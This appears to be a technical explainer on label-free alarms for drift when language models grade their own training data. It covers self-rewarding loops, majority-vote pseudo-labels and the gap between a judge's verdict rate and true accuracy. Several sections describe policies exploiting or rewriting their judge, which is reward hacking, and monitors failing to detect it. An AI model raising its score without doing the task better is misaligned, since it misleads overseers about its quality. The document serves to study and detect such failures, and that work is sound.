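# Label-free alarms for self-reinforcing drift when AI models grade their own training data

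## How models come to grade their own training data

A label-free alarm is a statistic that signals when a language model's training may have begun to reinforce the model's own errors. Developers can compute it without having the correct answers. They build language models in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a large body of text. In post-training, it writes answers, something scores them, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

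In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and developers train a scoring model, called the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. For mathematics and code, a program can often compare the answer with a known solution or run tests on it, but many tasks have neither a known solution nor tests. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, that human evaluation costs more as answers grow longer, and that on tasks near expert difficulty, evaluators may need a model's help to find errors. Developers therefore use language models as graders, sometimes including the model they are training.

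### A model that marks its own sums

Suppose a model practises addition and marks its own work. For 47 + 38 it usually writes 85, but sometimes it drops the carried 1 and writes 75.

The *policy* is the model under training, which produces the answers. The *judge* is the model whose verdicts or scores become the training signal; here it is the same model with a different prompt. A *label* is a trusted correct answer or human judgement from outside the loop, such as a calculator's 85. A figure is *label-free* if it can be computed from the output of the policy and the judge alone, such as the share of sums that the judge accepts.

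Suppose the judge accepts dropped-carry answers more often than other wrong answers. This is a *skew*, a systematic tilt in verdicts or outputs that true quality does not explain. Training makes dropped-carry answers more common, so the next batch of training data contains more of them, and a judge that shares the policy's weights may accept them even more often. *Runaway drift* is skew that grows from round to round in this way because each round trains on the last round's skewed output. A *tripwire* is a statistic with a threshold that the team sets in advance, and crossing it pauses training or triggers an inspection. For example, if the judge accepted 70 per cent of sums at the start, a team might stop the run if that rate ever rises above 90 per cent.

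### How grades change the policy

Two training algorithms recur in this field. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns from pairs of answers to one prompt, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. It compares the policy's probabilities π with those of a frozen reference model, π_ref, and minimises

loss = −log σ(β·m), where m = log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)].

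Here σ is the logistic function, β is a constant, and m is one version of the *preference margin*, the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer. The loss depends only on this gap, so the loss can fall even while both answers become less probable.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) learns from scores. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, the judge gives each answer a score r, and the algorithm computes an advantage for each:

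advantage = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. Yang and colleagues explain that the group's mean replaces a second network, about as large as the policy, that an older algorithm called PPO needs. Many versions add a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from a reference model's.

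Under this formula, if the judge adds one point to every answer in a group, the average score rises but the advantages and the training do not change. A skew does damage by changing the score differences between answers to the same prompt. When every answer in a group gets the same score, its scores provide no learning signal.

### Reinforcement learning from AI feedback

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a separate language model grades the policy's answers to prompts, and only the policy learns. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trace the name to Constitutional AI, a method that Bai and colleagues published in 2022. That method trained a reward model on a language model's feedback instead of human comparisons, then kept the reward model fixed while using it to train the policy. In 2023, Lee and colleagues found that RLAIF performed about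 as well as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They also tried a version without a reward model, in which the language model scored the policy's answers directly.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a small policy, such as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, write eight answers to each prompt. A judge from the Qwen3 family rated each answer from 0 to 9. The reward was the judge's expected score, which is the average of all possible scores weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. GRPO then used these rewards to update the policy. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps.

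A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, served as a reference judge outside the policy's training loop. When the training judges gave scores without reasoning first, those scores kept climbing while the reference judge's scores began to fall. The *onset* is the step at which the judge's score and true quality begin to diverge, and here the reference judge's score stands in for true quality. The training judge's weights stayed fixed during these runs, while the policy moved towards outputs that the judge overrated.

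### Self-rewarding models

Yuan and colleagues removed the separate judge. Their loop began with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which they first fine-tuned on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of grading. To make the grading examples they let a model write the scores and kept those that agreed with human rankings. Then came the self-rewarding rounds:

1. A fixed model writes new prompts.
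2. The policy writes four candidate answers to each.
3. The same policy, with a grading prompt, awards each candidate up to five points, for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It does so three times, and the average counts.
4. The best and worst candidates become a preference pair. If their scores tie, the pair goes in the bin.
5. DPO trains the policy on the pairs, and the resulting model both answers and grades in the next round.

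The first such round used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers side by side. The model from the first round won 55.5 per cent of comparisons against its predecessor and lost 11.7 per cent, while the model from the second round won 47.7 per cent against the first-round model and lost 12.5 per cent. The models also got better at grading, although nobody had added new grading examples. On pairs of answers that people had ranked, agreement with the human ranking rose from 78.7 per cent to 80.4 per cent after the first round and 81.7 per cent after the second.

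This founding result for the method is encouraging, but it covers one starting model and very few rounds. Over those rounds, the average answer more than doubled in length. Yuan and colleagues pointed out that length correlates with estimated quality, and they left open whether their loop could lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. The researchers also judged answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written which answer, and their ranking of the models agreed with GPT-4's.

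In the formal version of the loop in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), each DPO update uses the previous round's model as its reference. This matters for monitoring because the reference changes every round, so each update can look small while the total distance from the first model keeps growing.

### Majority-vote pseudo-labels

A loop can also run without a grading prompt. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from questions without answers. The policy answers each question 64 times, and the loop treats the most frequent final answer, called the *pseudo-label*, as correct. Answers that match it earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. GRPO then trains the policy on 32 of the 64 answers.

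In the arithmetic example, suppose the model answers 47 + 38 eight times, giving 75 five times and 85 three times. The pseudo-label is 75, the majority answer. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each wrong answer receives an advantage of about +0.77 and each right answer about −1.29. Training therefore makes the policy less likely to give the correct sum, and the wrong answer's share of the vote can grow in later rounds. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this failure.

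Training a model on its own majority answer helps when the majority is right. Zuo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on the questions of AIME 2024, a school competition, without the answers. Its accuracy on them rose from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same method lowered the model's accuracy from 29.1 to 27.7 per cent.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used nearly the same algorithm and identified the weak point in its objective, which rewards agreement whether or not the answers are correct. A policy that gave the same answer to every question would receive the maximum reward.

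### Repeated distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual practice for language models, in which developers collect a strong teacher's answers to a pool of prompts and fine-tune the student to make those answers more probable. The procedure treats the teacher's answers as correct without grading them, so if the teacher writes 75, the student learns 75. This becomes a loop when each student serves as the teacher for the next model.

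In a newer variant, the student writes the answers and the teacher's probabilities serve as the grade for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model family from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training a single student this way with more than ten specialist teachers. This is only one generation of distillation, but a chain of generations can form even if nobody plans it, because models train on web text, which now includes a great deal written by earlier models. DeepSeek filtered batches of auto-generated text out of its pretraining data to lower the risk of model collapse, the decline that can follow when models train on model output.

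### Loops in current systems

*DeepSeek-V4* also shows how far self-grading has moved into ordinary practice. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek replaced the conventional reward model with the policy itself, which grades answers against written criteria. The same weights therefore produce and grade the answers, and reinforcement learning trains both abilities jointly. DeepSeek says this needs only a minimal set of human annotations.

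Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, chose a design with more outside evidence. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the model writes several answers and ranks them by comparing pairs against a list of criteria, some written by people. Throughout the run, the developers keep training the model as a grader on tasks with checkable answers. They are relying on skill at these tasks to carry over to work such as creative writing, where answers can't be checked this way.

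### What a team can want from an alarm

These loops already produce scores, votes, pairs and probabilities at every training step, and averaging them takes almost no extra compute. Zuo and colleagues tracked their own runs using metrics that needed no answer key.

Labels are harder to obtain. In the set-up of Shafayat and colleagues, each training step draws 32 answers to each of 16 questions, or 512 in total. If the questions were sums, 16 correct results would be enough to grade all 512. If they were essays, somebody would have to read every one, and training would have moved on by hundreds of steps before they finished. Using a stronger model to check the answers is still expensive, since Kou and colleagues calculate that N prompts with K answers each require about N × K calls. For the hardest problems, labels may not be available at all.

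The usefulness of label-free statistics depends on the task. The easiest task is detecting change, which means noticing that a statistic has moved further than its ordinary fluctuation would explain. Label-free statistics are well suited to this, provided the team knows how much they fluctuate in a healthy run.

Establishing that the change is harmful is much harder. Suppose the arithmetic model's answers to each sum used to agree 60 per cent of the time and now agree 90 per cent of the time. The model may have learned to carry, or it may have learned never to carry. The agreement figure is the same in both cases, and drawing more answers would not show which had happened. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) split the error of a majority vote into chance variation from polling a limited number of answers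 and bias in the answer the model would favour however many times it answered. They conclude that this bias is generally unidentifiable without external supervision. The drop on GPQA was noticed because that test has an answer key. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) calls it an open question when label-free training works, and its list of known failures includes outright collapse and the loss of correct answers to a wrong consensus.

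An alarm also has to come soon after drift begins, before the damage is hard to undo. On one set of competition problems, Shafayat and colleagues saw test accuracy peak at around 400 to 600 steps and then fall. The reward the model gave itself and its KL divergence from the starting model both jumped, but only at about the time accuracy collapsed. An alarm on either figure would have caught the change and prevented further wasted training, but the team would still have needed a copy of the model saved before the jump to recover the lost accuracy.

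## How a small skew grows from round to round

How much warning an alarm can give depends on how fast the skew grows. For majority-vote rewards, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derived a formula for that growth. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

### The odds of the majority answer

The derivation starts from a standard training objective. The policy should maximise

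average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference),

where the second term is the KL divergence from a reference model and β sets how strongly it pulls the policy back towards that model. The best policy for this objective has a known form. Take each answer's probability under the reference model, multiply it by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescale the results so that they add up to one.

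In a majority vote, r is 1 for the most common answer and 0 for every other answer. If the most common answer has a share p of the probability, a full update gives it

new share = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

The rule is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the share of the majority answer divided by the combined share of all other answers. A full update multiplies the odds by e^(1/β). He et al. then use the updated policy as the reference for the next round, so the multiplications compound.

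With β = 1, the factor is e, or about 2.72. If the model gives its most common answer to 47 + 38 in 40 per cent of attempts, the odds of that answer are 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. One full update raises the odds to 1.81, which is a share of 64 per cent. The table continues the calculation. The last column covers the case where the most common answer is 75 and the right answer, 85, started at 35 per cent.

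| Full updates | Share of the majority answer | Accuracy if the majority is right | Accuracy if the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

The rule does not use the correct sum. A five-point lead at the start determines whether accuracy ends at 97 per cent or 2 per cent. The second column is the same in both cases, and it is the only column that a team without labels could compute.

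By the end the error is also hard to undo. When the majority answer's share is 0.97, about four in five groups of eight answers contain only that answer, so they provide no training signal. Even if the team switched to a perfect judge at this point, the model would seldom produce the right answer for it to reward.

### Full updates and real training steps

He et al. turned this calculation into a theorem that the majority answer's share converges to 1 under two assumptions. The first is that the same answer stays in the majority throughout, which is more likely to hold when the policy answers each question many times. The second is that every update increases that answer's share. The proof needs a slightly stronger version of the second assumption, in which each update covers at least a minimum fraction η of the distance to the full update.

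With full updates, the remaining gap to 1 is eventually multiplied by e^(−1/β) each round, which is 0.37 when β = 1. Real training usually takes one gradient step on a batch and then collects new answers, which moves the policy only part of the way to the full update. If each step covers a tenth of that distance, the gap is eventually multiplied by about 0.94 per round, so the policy approaches the same end point much more slowly.

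In practice, small update steps limit the skew more than the penalty does. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained their models with β = 0.001 in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*. At that value, a single full update would multiply the odds by e^1000, which turns any majority into a certainty. Many training runs keep the original model as the reference throughout. That would stop the compounding in the table, since every round would multiply the starting odds and the share would stay at 0.64. But with β as small as 0.001, even one multiplication would make the majority answer a certainty.

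To check the theorem's assumptions, He and colleagues trained a model on four mathematics problems, one at a time, and drew 1,024 answers at every step. The answer that was most common at the start had a share of 7 to 15 per cent, which rose to between 80 and 91 per cent by step 20 and at least 98.5 per cent by step 50, and it never lost its lead. The growth was uneven: on one problem, the share took until step 15 to rise from 13 to 49 per cent, then reached 91 per cent by step 20. An alarm set at 90 per cent would have gone off when the change was nearly over.

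They also tested whether training can reach the full update. They collected votes once on 1,024 problems, kept the resulting rewards fixed, and took 1,024 gradient steps on them. The policy's agreement with the vote reached 100 per cent, while its accuracy on three sets of competition problems fell to zero.

The formula treats each question separately, but training on one question changes the answers to others. The total effect on accuracy therefore depends on how many questions start with a correct majority answer and on how training on each one affects the others. In one of the paper's experiments, training on problems that the model got wrong even corrected its answers to two other problems.

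### Confident mistakes

Tan and colleagues studied the reward in the same loop. They compared each reward with the one an answer key would have given, and called the average difference the reward noise.

In the earlier vote on 47 + 38, 75 beat 85 by five answers to three. The vote rewards the five wrong answers and not the three right ones, so all eight rewards are wrong and the noise is 1. If the majority had been right, the noise would have been 0. Whenever the majority is wrong, the noise equals the share of the majority answer plus the share of the right answer, so it tends to be worst where the model is most confident.

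A softer reward scores each answer by its share of the vote, so 75 would get 0.625 and 85 would get 0.375, and the noise drops to 0.625. In this case the improvement disappears during training, because GRPO's rescaling turns both kinds of reward into the same advantages whenever a group contains only two different answers.

Tan and colleagues also measured coupling, which is how closely the reward matches the one the policy's own votes would have given. It equals 1 when the two are identical. Measuring coupling requires no labels, but in a plain majority-vote loop it is 1 by construction in both good and bad runs, so it cannot serve as an alarm there.

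To separate these effects, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on synthetic arithmetic with known answers and corrupted the rewards in controlled ways. More noise slowed learning and, past a certain level, made it collapse. With the amount of noise held constant, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones, because it pushes the policy towards a wrong answer as well as weakening the push towards the right one. Stronger coupling helped when the majority was right and hurt when it was wrong, as the odds formula predicts.

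In ordinary self-rewarding runs on the arithmetic data, the noise grew during training and shifted towards rewarding wrong answers. Tan and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on harder problems. Its average accuracy over six test sets was 25.7 per cent before training. Accuracy rose to 38.9 per cent after training with an answer key and to 33.0 per cent after training with majority voting, but fell to 13.4 per cent after training on a model judge's verdicts. Their remedy, which pools the votes of two separately trained policies and gives less weight to answers they disagree on, reached 37.5 per cent.

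Majority voting was clearly better than no training in this experiment, despite the self-confirming loop. Model verdicts were far worse, and the odds formula does not describe them.

### Exploiting a judge and rewriting it

Training against a judge can *exploit* it, moving the policy towards outputs that the judge overrates while the judge stays the same. If the judge shares weights with the policy, training can also *rewrite* the judge, because an update that changes the answers also changes the grading. The judge's scores rise in both cases, so the two failures can't be told apart from those scores alone.

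Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, separated them in an experiment on image generators. Their main model, Scale-RAE, can produce images and answer questions about them, so it can grade its own work. The reward was how strongly the model answered "Yes" when asked whether an image matched its prompt. The reward always came from the original, frozen weights in one version and from the weights under training in the other. They kept everything else the same and ran each version five times.

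The shared judge changed only as a side effect of training the generator, and the training algorithm never adjusted it to raise its scores. For outside evidence, Chen and Pan used a panel of three independently developed image scorers and two benchmarks, GenEval and DPG-Bench, which test whether images match their prompts.

With the frozen judge, the model's own score rose and the panel's score fell in all five runs. GenEval fell 7.6 points from 49.5, and DPG-Bench fell 3.0 points from 76.9. Since this judge was fixed, the loss must come from exploitation. With the shared judge, the drops were larger, at 9.4 and 3.9 points.

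The images themselves showed little sign of the drift. They kept 91 per cent of their original variety with the frozen judge and 85 per cent with the shared one, and they were no less typical of the starting model than its ordinary output. But they matched their prompts less well, so that a white truck, for example, became a van.

Chen and Pan repeated the experiment with a different self-made reward, the model's confidence in removing noise from its own images. Variety fell to about 60 per cent of its original level, but GenEval scores changed by at most 0.3 points. A monitor that tracked variety would have raised a stronger alarm for these runs than for the earlier ones, even though these did almost no harm on the benchmark.

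Chen and Pan tested for rewriting directly, because the larger drop under the shared judge does not prove it by itself. Before training, they prepared 300 prompts, each with one good and one bad image, and then had the judge score the same images at every checkpoint. They measured the probability that the judge ranks a good image above a bad one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The frozen judge stayed at 0.812, while the shared judge fell to a median of 0.630 over the five runs, the best of which ended at 0.669. Its score fell most on near misses, the bad images that almost matched the prompt.

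A team could run part of this test without labels by rescoring a fixed set of outputs. If the scores move, the shared judge has changed. But Chen and Pan note that any training of shared weights moves the scores, so movement alone is not evidence of harm. They needed to know which images were good to see that the ranking had become worse. The test also misses exploitation, since the frozen judge's result stayed at 0.812 while GenEval fell by 7.6 points.

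Freezing the judge prevents rewriting, but a frozen judge becomes less reliable as the policy's outputs move away from those it judged well. On the policy's current images, the rank correlation between the frozen judge and the outside panel fell from 0.76 to 0.18 during training. Chen and Pan tried to repair this over five rounds of 2,000 steps. After each round, they retrained the judge on current images that it had labelled itself, then froze it again. Agreement recovered to 0.50 after the first refresh but only to 0.19 after the fourth, and it fell again within every round. Because the judge was learning from its own labels, it had no new information to correct its blind spots.

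Increasing the penalty for moving away from the starting model did not solve the problem either. Penalties weak enough to let the policy learn still left a drop in the panel's score, and stronger ones suppressed the learning. Chen and Pan ended up sending a small share of outputs to the outside scorers. They also saw the same failure, though smaller, in a better image generator, Show-o2, where GenEval fell by 3.6 points even though they had locked the judge early in training.

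The evidence for rewriting comes from images, and it is uncertain how far it applies to text. Exploitation has a close parallel in Liu and colleagues' runs of language models against fixed judges. Rewriting is at least possible wherever the same weights both answer and grade, as in DeepSeek-V4. However, DeepSeek also trains the model's grading ability, which may protect it. Chen and Pan did not do this with their shared judge.

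### Loops that settle down

A model's skew can stay bounded even when the model trains on its own output for many rounds. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) worked out a condition for this in the case of a model that repeatedly trains on internet data, some of which its earlier versions labelled.

Suppose that in every round people label m new examples and the current model labels k, and that all of these join the training data. Suppose also that each newly trained model exaggerates the skew in its training data by at most δ. A simplified version of the argument looks for the point at which the skew stops growing. Call the extra skew in the data at that point b. The human labels add no extra skew, and the model's labels carry b + δ, so

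b = k/(m + k) · (b + δ), which gives b = (k/m)·δ.

The model adds a further δ of its own, so its total extra skew is at most

(m + k)/m · δ.

If people supply half of the new labels, the limit is 2δ, however many rounds follow. If they supply a fifth, it is 5δ. In a loop that trains only on its own labels, m is zero and the theorem gives no limit. That doesn't prove that such a loop will drift without limit.

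The size of δ depends on how the model chooses its labels. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photographs of female health workers, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. If the model always picks the more likely label, it labels every one of them a nurse, and the next training set is more skewed than the last. If it instead samples labels in proportion to their probability, it labels two thirds of them nurses and the balance stays the same. Majority voting resembles the first method because it picks the most likely answer.

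Their experiments mostly fit this account. In an image-classification task where half the pictures showed dogs, the share that the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 per cent over 90 rounds when the model supplied 80 per cent of new labels, and by 0.3 per cent when it supplied half. In a task of describing people's activities, women made up 70 per cent of the people in a group of categories, but the first model already labelled 90 per cent as women. With δ at about 20 points, the formula's limit is above 100 per cent, so it does not constrain the result. After 16 rounds, the model labelled 97 per cent as women when it supplied most of the new labels, and 95 per cent when it supplied half.

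Taori and Hashimoto also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on text that included a growing share of its own output. They counted quotation marks, which were common in its repetitive output. The average count per passage rose from 0.4 to 0.6 in 13 rounds when the model sampled its text. When it searched for the most probable text, the count rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which exceeded the theoretical limit. In the original data, 23 per cent of passages were toxic. Under the same search method, the share fell from 14.5 to 11.5 per cent, so an alarm set off only by increases would have missed this drift.

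In the dog experiment, the model's accuracy improved simply because it had more data, even as its skew grew. Better test results therefore don't rule out a growing skew.

### What the guarantees for self-rewarding guarantee

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* offers a more optimistic theorem that needs no human labels. The paper studies a simplified loop in which an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability the model already gives it. If the pull towards the previous model has strength 1, a full update squares the ratio between the probabilities of any two answers. A ratio of 5 to 3 becomes 25 to 9 after one round and 625 to 81 after two.

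The theorem assumes that the model class contains the ideal result of each update. It also assumes that the probability of the model's most likely answer never falls below a fixed minimum, for any prompt in any round, and that this answer always leads the runner-up by a fixed margin. Under these conditions, more training pairs per round reduce the proportion of prompts on which the model has not concentrated its probability on one answer, and the effect of a poor starting model decays exponentially with the number of rounds.

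The theorem counts the final model as undecided, and therefore a failure, when it gives too little probability to its own most probable answer, whether or not that answer is correct. A model that wrongly answers 75 to 47 + 38 every time counts as a complete success. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* describes its result as a safeguard against model collapse. The result does rule out one kind of collapse, in which the model loses all confidence in its answers, but it gives no protection against confident errors. The convergence it proves is much the same as in He and colleagues' theorem.

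An experiment on classifiers gives better evidence of a real improvement. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) had models from the Qwen3 family label a dataset while reasoning step by step. They then trained each model to give its own labels in a single token, without reasoning, and repeated the cycle five times. Performance rose with each round and approached that of a model trained on true labels.

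Unlike a majority vote, this loop takes its labels from a better process than the one being trained, because the model classifies more accurately when it reasons. The labelling process may also improve during training. In a separate test with true labels, single-token training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy when it reasoned from 0.84 to 0.94, on a ranking measure where 1 is perfect. This probably explains why the loop kept improving, but Martin and Roger tested few tasks, mostly on one model family, and five rounds may be too few for a slow drift to appear. A loop whose labels are no more accurate than the model's direct answers has less to gain from another round.

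### A loop small enough to measure exactly

Nobody can list every possible answer from a real language model, so researchers can only estimate true quality and the judge's accuracy. *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026) describes a loop in which both can be calculated. Each output is a sequence of four symbols from an alphabet of eight, which gives 4,096 possibilities. Each has a fixed true quality, which the judge learns only roughly before the loop begins. The policy and the judge are small neural networks, and in the basic version both keep training on the policy's output.

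Sarr tracked four quantities in five runs. True quality rose sharply in the first round and then barely changed. The judge's agreement with true quality fell, most steeply at the start. The policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its choices are, collapsed. By the third round, the policy was producing nearly the same output every time. The judge's average score for the policy's output rose throughout.

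Only the last two quantities would be available without labels. The judge's score kept rising after the policy had stopped improving, so it could not show when the improvement ended. The entropy gave a clear signal, but it became extreme only after true quality had levelled off.

Sarr then changed how the judge was trained. The table gives the average results at the end of each set of runs. Agreement is a rank correlation with true quality over all 4,096 outputs.

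| Version of the loop | True quality | Judge's agreement with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Judge trained alongside the policy | 1.59 | 0.45 |
| Judge frozen | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Judge updated once per ten policy updates | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| Slow updates plus a small labelled sample | 1.98 | 0.72 |
| Average of several judges | 1.75 | 0.48 |
| Judge constantly corrected with true quality | 2.21 | 0.99 |

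Freezing the judge kept its agreement high but produced almost no gain in quality, which is consistent with Chen and Pan's finding that a frozen judge can still be exploited. Slowing the judge down helped much more. Averaging several judges mainly improved one bad run and did not improve the better runs.

A world of 4,096 outputs is far simpler than language, so its collapse within three rounds is weak evidence of how quickly a large model would drift. In the frozen judge's row, the judge agreed with true quality as well at the end as at the start, when measured over all possible outputs, but the policy trained on it did hardly better than the one whose judge had drifted. Monitoring at any scale therefore needs to track the judge's accuracy on the outputs that the policy currently favours, which can fall while the average over a fixed test set stays high.

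## Verdict rates: what a rising share of approvals can reveal

The *verdict rate*, also called the pass rate, is the share of answers that a judge accepts. Unlike the judge's accuracy, it can be measured without labels. If the judge gives scores, the team must first decide which score counts as acceptance. Training against a judge rewards approval, so the rate tends to rise during a run, but it is hard to work out why the judge is approving more answers.

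### One number, three unknowns

Two properties of the judge matter here. Its *true-positive rate* is the share of right answers that it accepts, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Every accepted answer is either right or wrong, so

verdict rate = accuracy × true-positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the same equation, which statisticians use for any test that sometimes gives the wrong result. A team without labels can measure the left-hand side but none of the three quantities on the right.

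Suppose the model that practises addition gets 60 per cent of its sums right at the start, and its judge accepts 95 per cent of the right answers and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. The verdict rate is then 69 per cent. Some weeks later it has risen to 82 per cent. The table shows three of the many ways this could have happened.

| | Accuracy | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Verdict rate |
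|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 95% | 30% | 69% |
| The model learned to carry | 80% | 95% | 30% | 82% |
| The judge accepts more wrong sums | 60% | 95% | 62.5% | 82% |
| The sums got worse and the judge accepts more of them | 50% | 95% | 69% | 82% |

The approval rate can also stay level while the answers get worse, if the false-positive rate rises enough to offset the fall in accuracy. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) describes a similar case in programming. When the researchers generated new answers from two trained models, many were not valid code, yet the scores based on a judge's reading remained high. They could not establish the cause because records of the original model files and serving set-up were missing.

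If a team knows both of the judge's rates, it can solve the equation for accuracy:

accuracy = (verdict rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

With the figures in the table's first row, (0.69 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) gives back 0.60. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models. The two rates have to come from a calibration set, a sample of labelled answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that using one calibration for several models assumes that the two rates are the same for all of them. In a training loop every checkpoint is a new model, and training pushes it towards the mistakes that the judge accepts, so an old calibration becomes less reliable as the model drifts.

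The source of the calibration answers also matters. In *Verification Mirage*, a study of questions about medical images, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models check wrong answers without telling them which model had produced each one. All six were more likely to accept their own mistakes than other models' mistakes. After adjusting for each model's general leniency, the odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high for its own mistakes. A self-grading judge calibrated on another model's answers would therefore look stricter than it is.

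A very high verdict rate is no more informative than a moderate one. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that screened the conversations of automated transaction agents for failures. The judge caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. If such a judge flags nothing, its verdict rate is 100 per cent, but the true failure rate could still be anything. The paper concludes that only independent human data can put a limit on the true rate.

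### A judge that approved 94 per cent of answers

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration of the problem in a training loop. The main experiment used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions. The same model then scored every answer from 0 to 1 without seeing the correct one, accepting those that scored at least 0.5. DPO trained the policy on pairs of accepted and rejected answers to the same question. For the audit, Zhou checked answers to separate test questions against an answer key that neither the policy nor the judge ever saw.

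The experiment was designed to keep the policy's accuracy low. The policy had to reply in a fixed format with its reasoning mode switched off, and it solved only 20.9 per cent of the 1,319 test problems. About four in five answers were therefore wrong, which left many that a lenient judge could wrongly approve.

Training raised the verdict rate from 71.6 to 93.8 per cent, averaged over three runs with different random seeds. Accuracy went from 20.9 to 20.2 per cent. In the run Zhou calls the most conservative, the false-positive rate rose from 65.1 to 90.6 per cent while the judge went on accepting about 96 per cent of right answers, so it ended up accepting wrong answers almost as often as right ones. When Zhou extended the training to five rounds, the verdict rate stayed near 90 per cent and accuracy still did not move.

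Suppose a team had been watching this run without the answer key, but had calibrated the judge at the start. Assuming that the judge's error rates had stayed the same, it would have calculated

(0.938 − 0.651) / (0.964 − 0.651) = 0.92.

The team would have concluded that accuracy had risen from 21 to 92 per cent, when it had not improved at all. A rise that large should arouse suspicion, but it would have seemed possible, because the same model solves 93 per cent of these problems when it has room to reason. An alarm set at a verdict rate of, say, 85 per cent would have gone off, but it would also have gone off if the model had learned to solve the problems.

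A calibrated team has one check that needs no further labels. If the judge's error rates are fixed, the verdict rate cannot exceed the true-positive rate, because even a policy that is always right gets only that share of its answers accepted. If a judge accepted 85 per cent of right answers at the start and now accepts 90 per cent of all answers, its error rates must have changed. The check would have failed to raise an alarm here, because the verdict rate of 93.8 per cent is still below the limit of about 96.

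Recalibrating after training would not have made the formula very useful either. At the start, an error of one percentage point in the measured verdict rate would shift the accuracy estimate by about three points. By the end, the gap between the judge's two rates was only 0.059, so the same error would shift the estimate by 17 points.

To test whether the judge's approval had caused the rise, Zhou ran DPO on the same data but rewarded answers for matching the answer key. Accuracy rose by three points, and the gap between verdict rate and accuracy changed by less than one point. In the matching run with the judge's reward, the verdict rate rose by 14 points while accuracy stayed flat, so the reward caused the rise, not DPO.

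The control run also shows how little this judge's verdict rate rises with real progress. At the judge's initial error rates, a three-point gain in accuracy should raise the verdict rate by only 0.03 × 0.313, or about one point, which is less than the spread between seeds in the main experiment. Yet the rate responded strongly to a failure. For a judge this weak, a large and sudden rise is therefore more likely to be a sign of failure than of progress, although this is only a plausibility argument and depends on how fast the policy could really have learned.

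### How large the gap can get

Subtracting accuracy from both sides of the identity gives the gap between what the judge reports and the truth:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × (1 − true-positive rate).

The gap is at most 1 − accuracy, because the false-positive rate cannot exceed 1 and the second term only reduces the gap. In other words, a judge cannot wrongly accept more answers than there are wrong answers. Zhou compared this limit with results from several settings.

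| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | False-positive rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, mathematics, reasoning off | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 90.6% |
| 8B model, mathematics, reasoning off | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points | 93.0% |
| 4B model, mathematics, reasoning on | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 54.0% |
| 4B model, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points | not reported |

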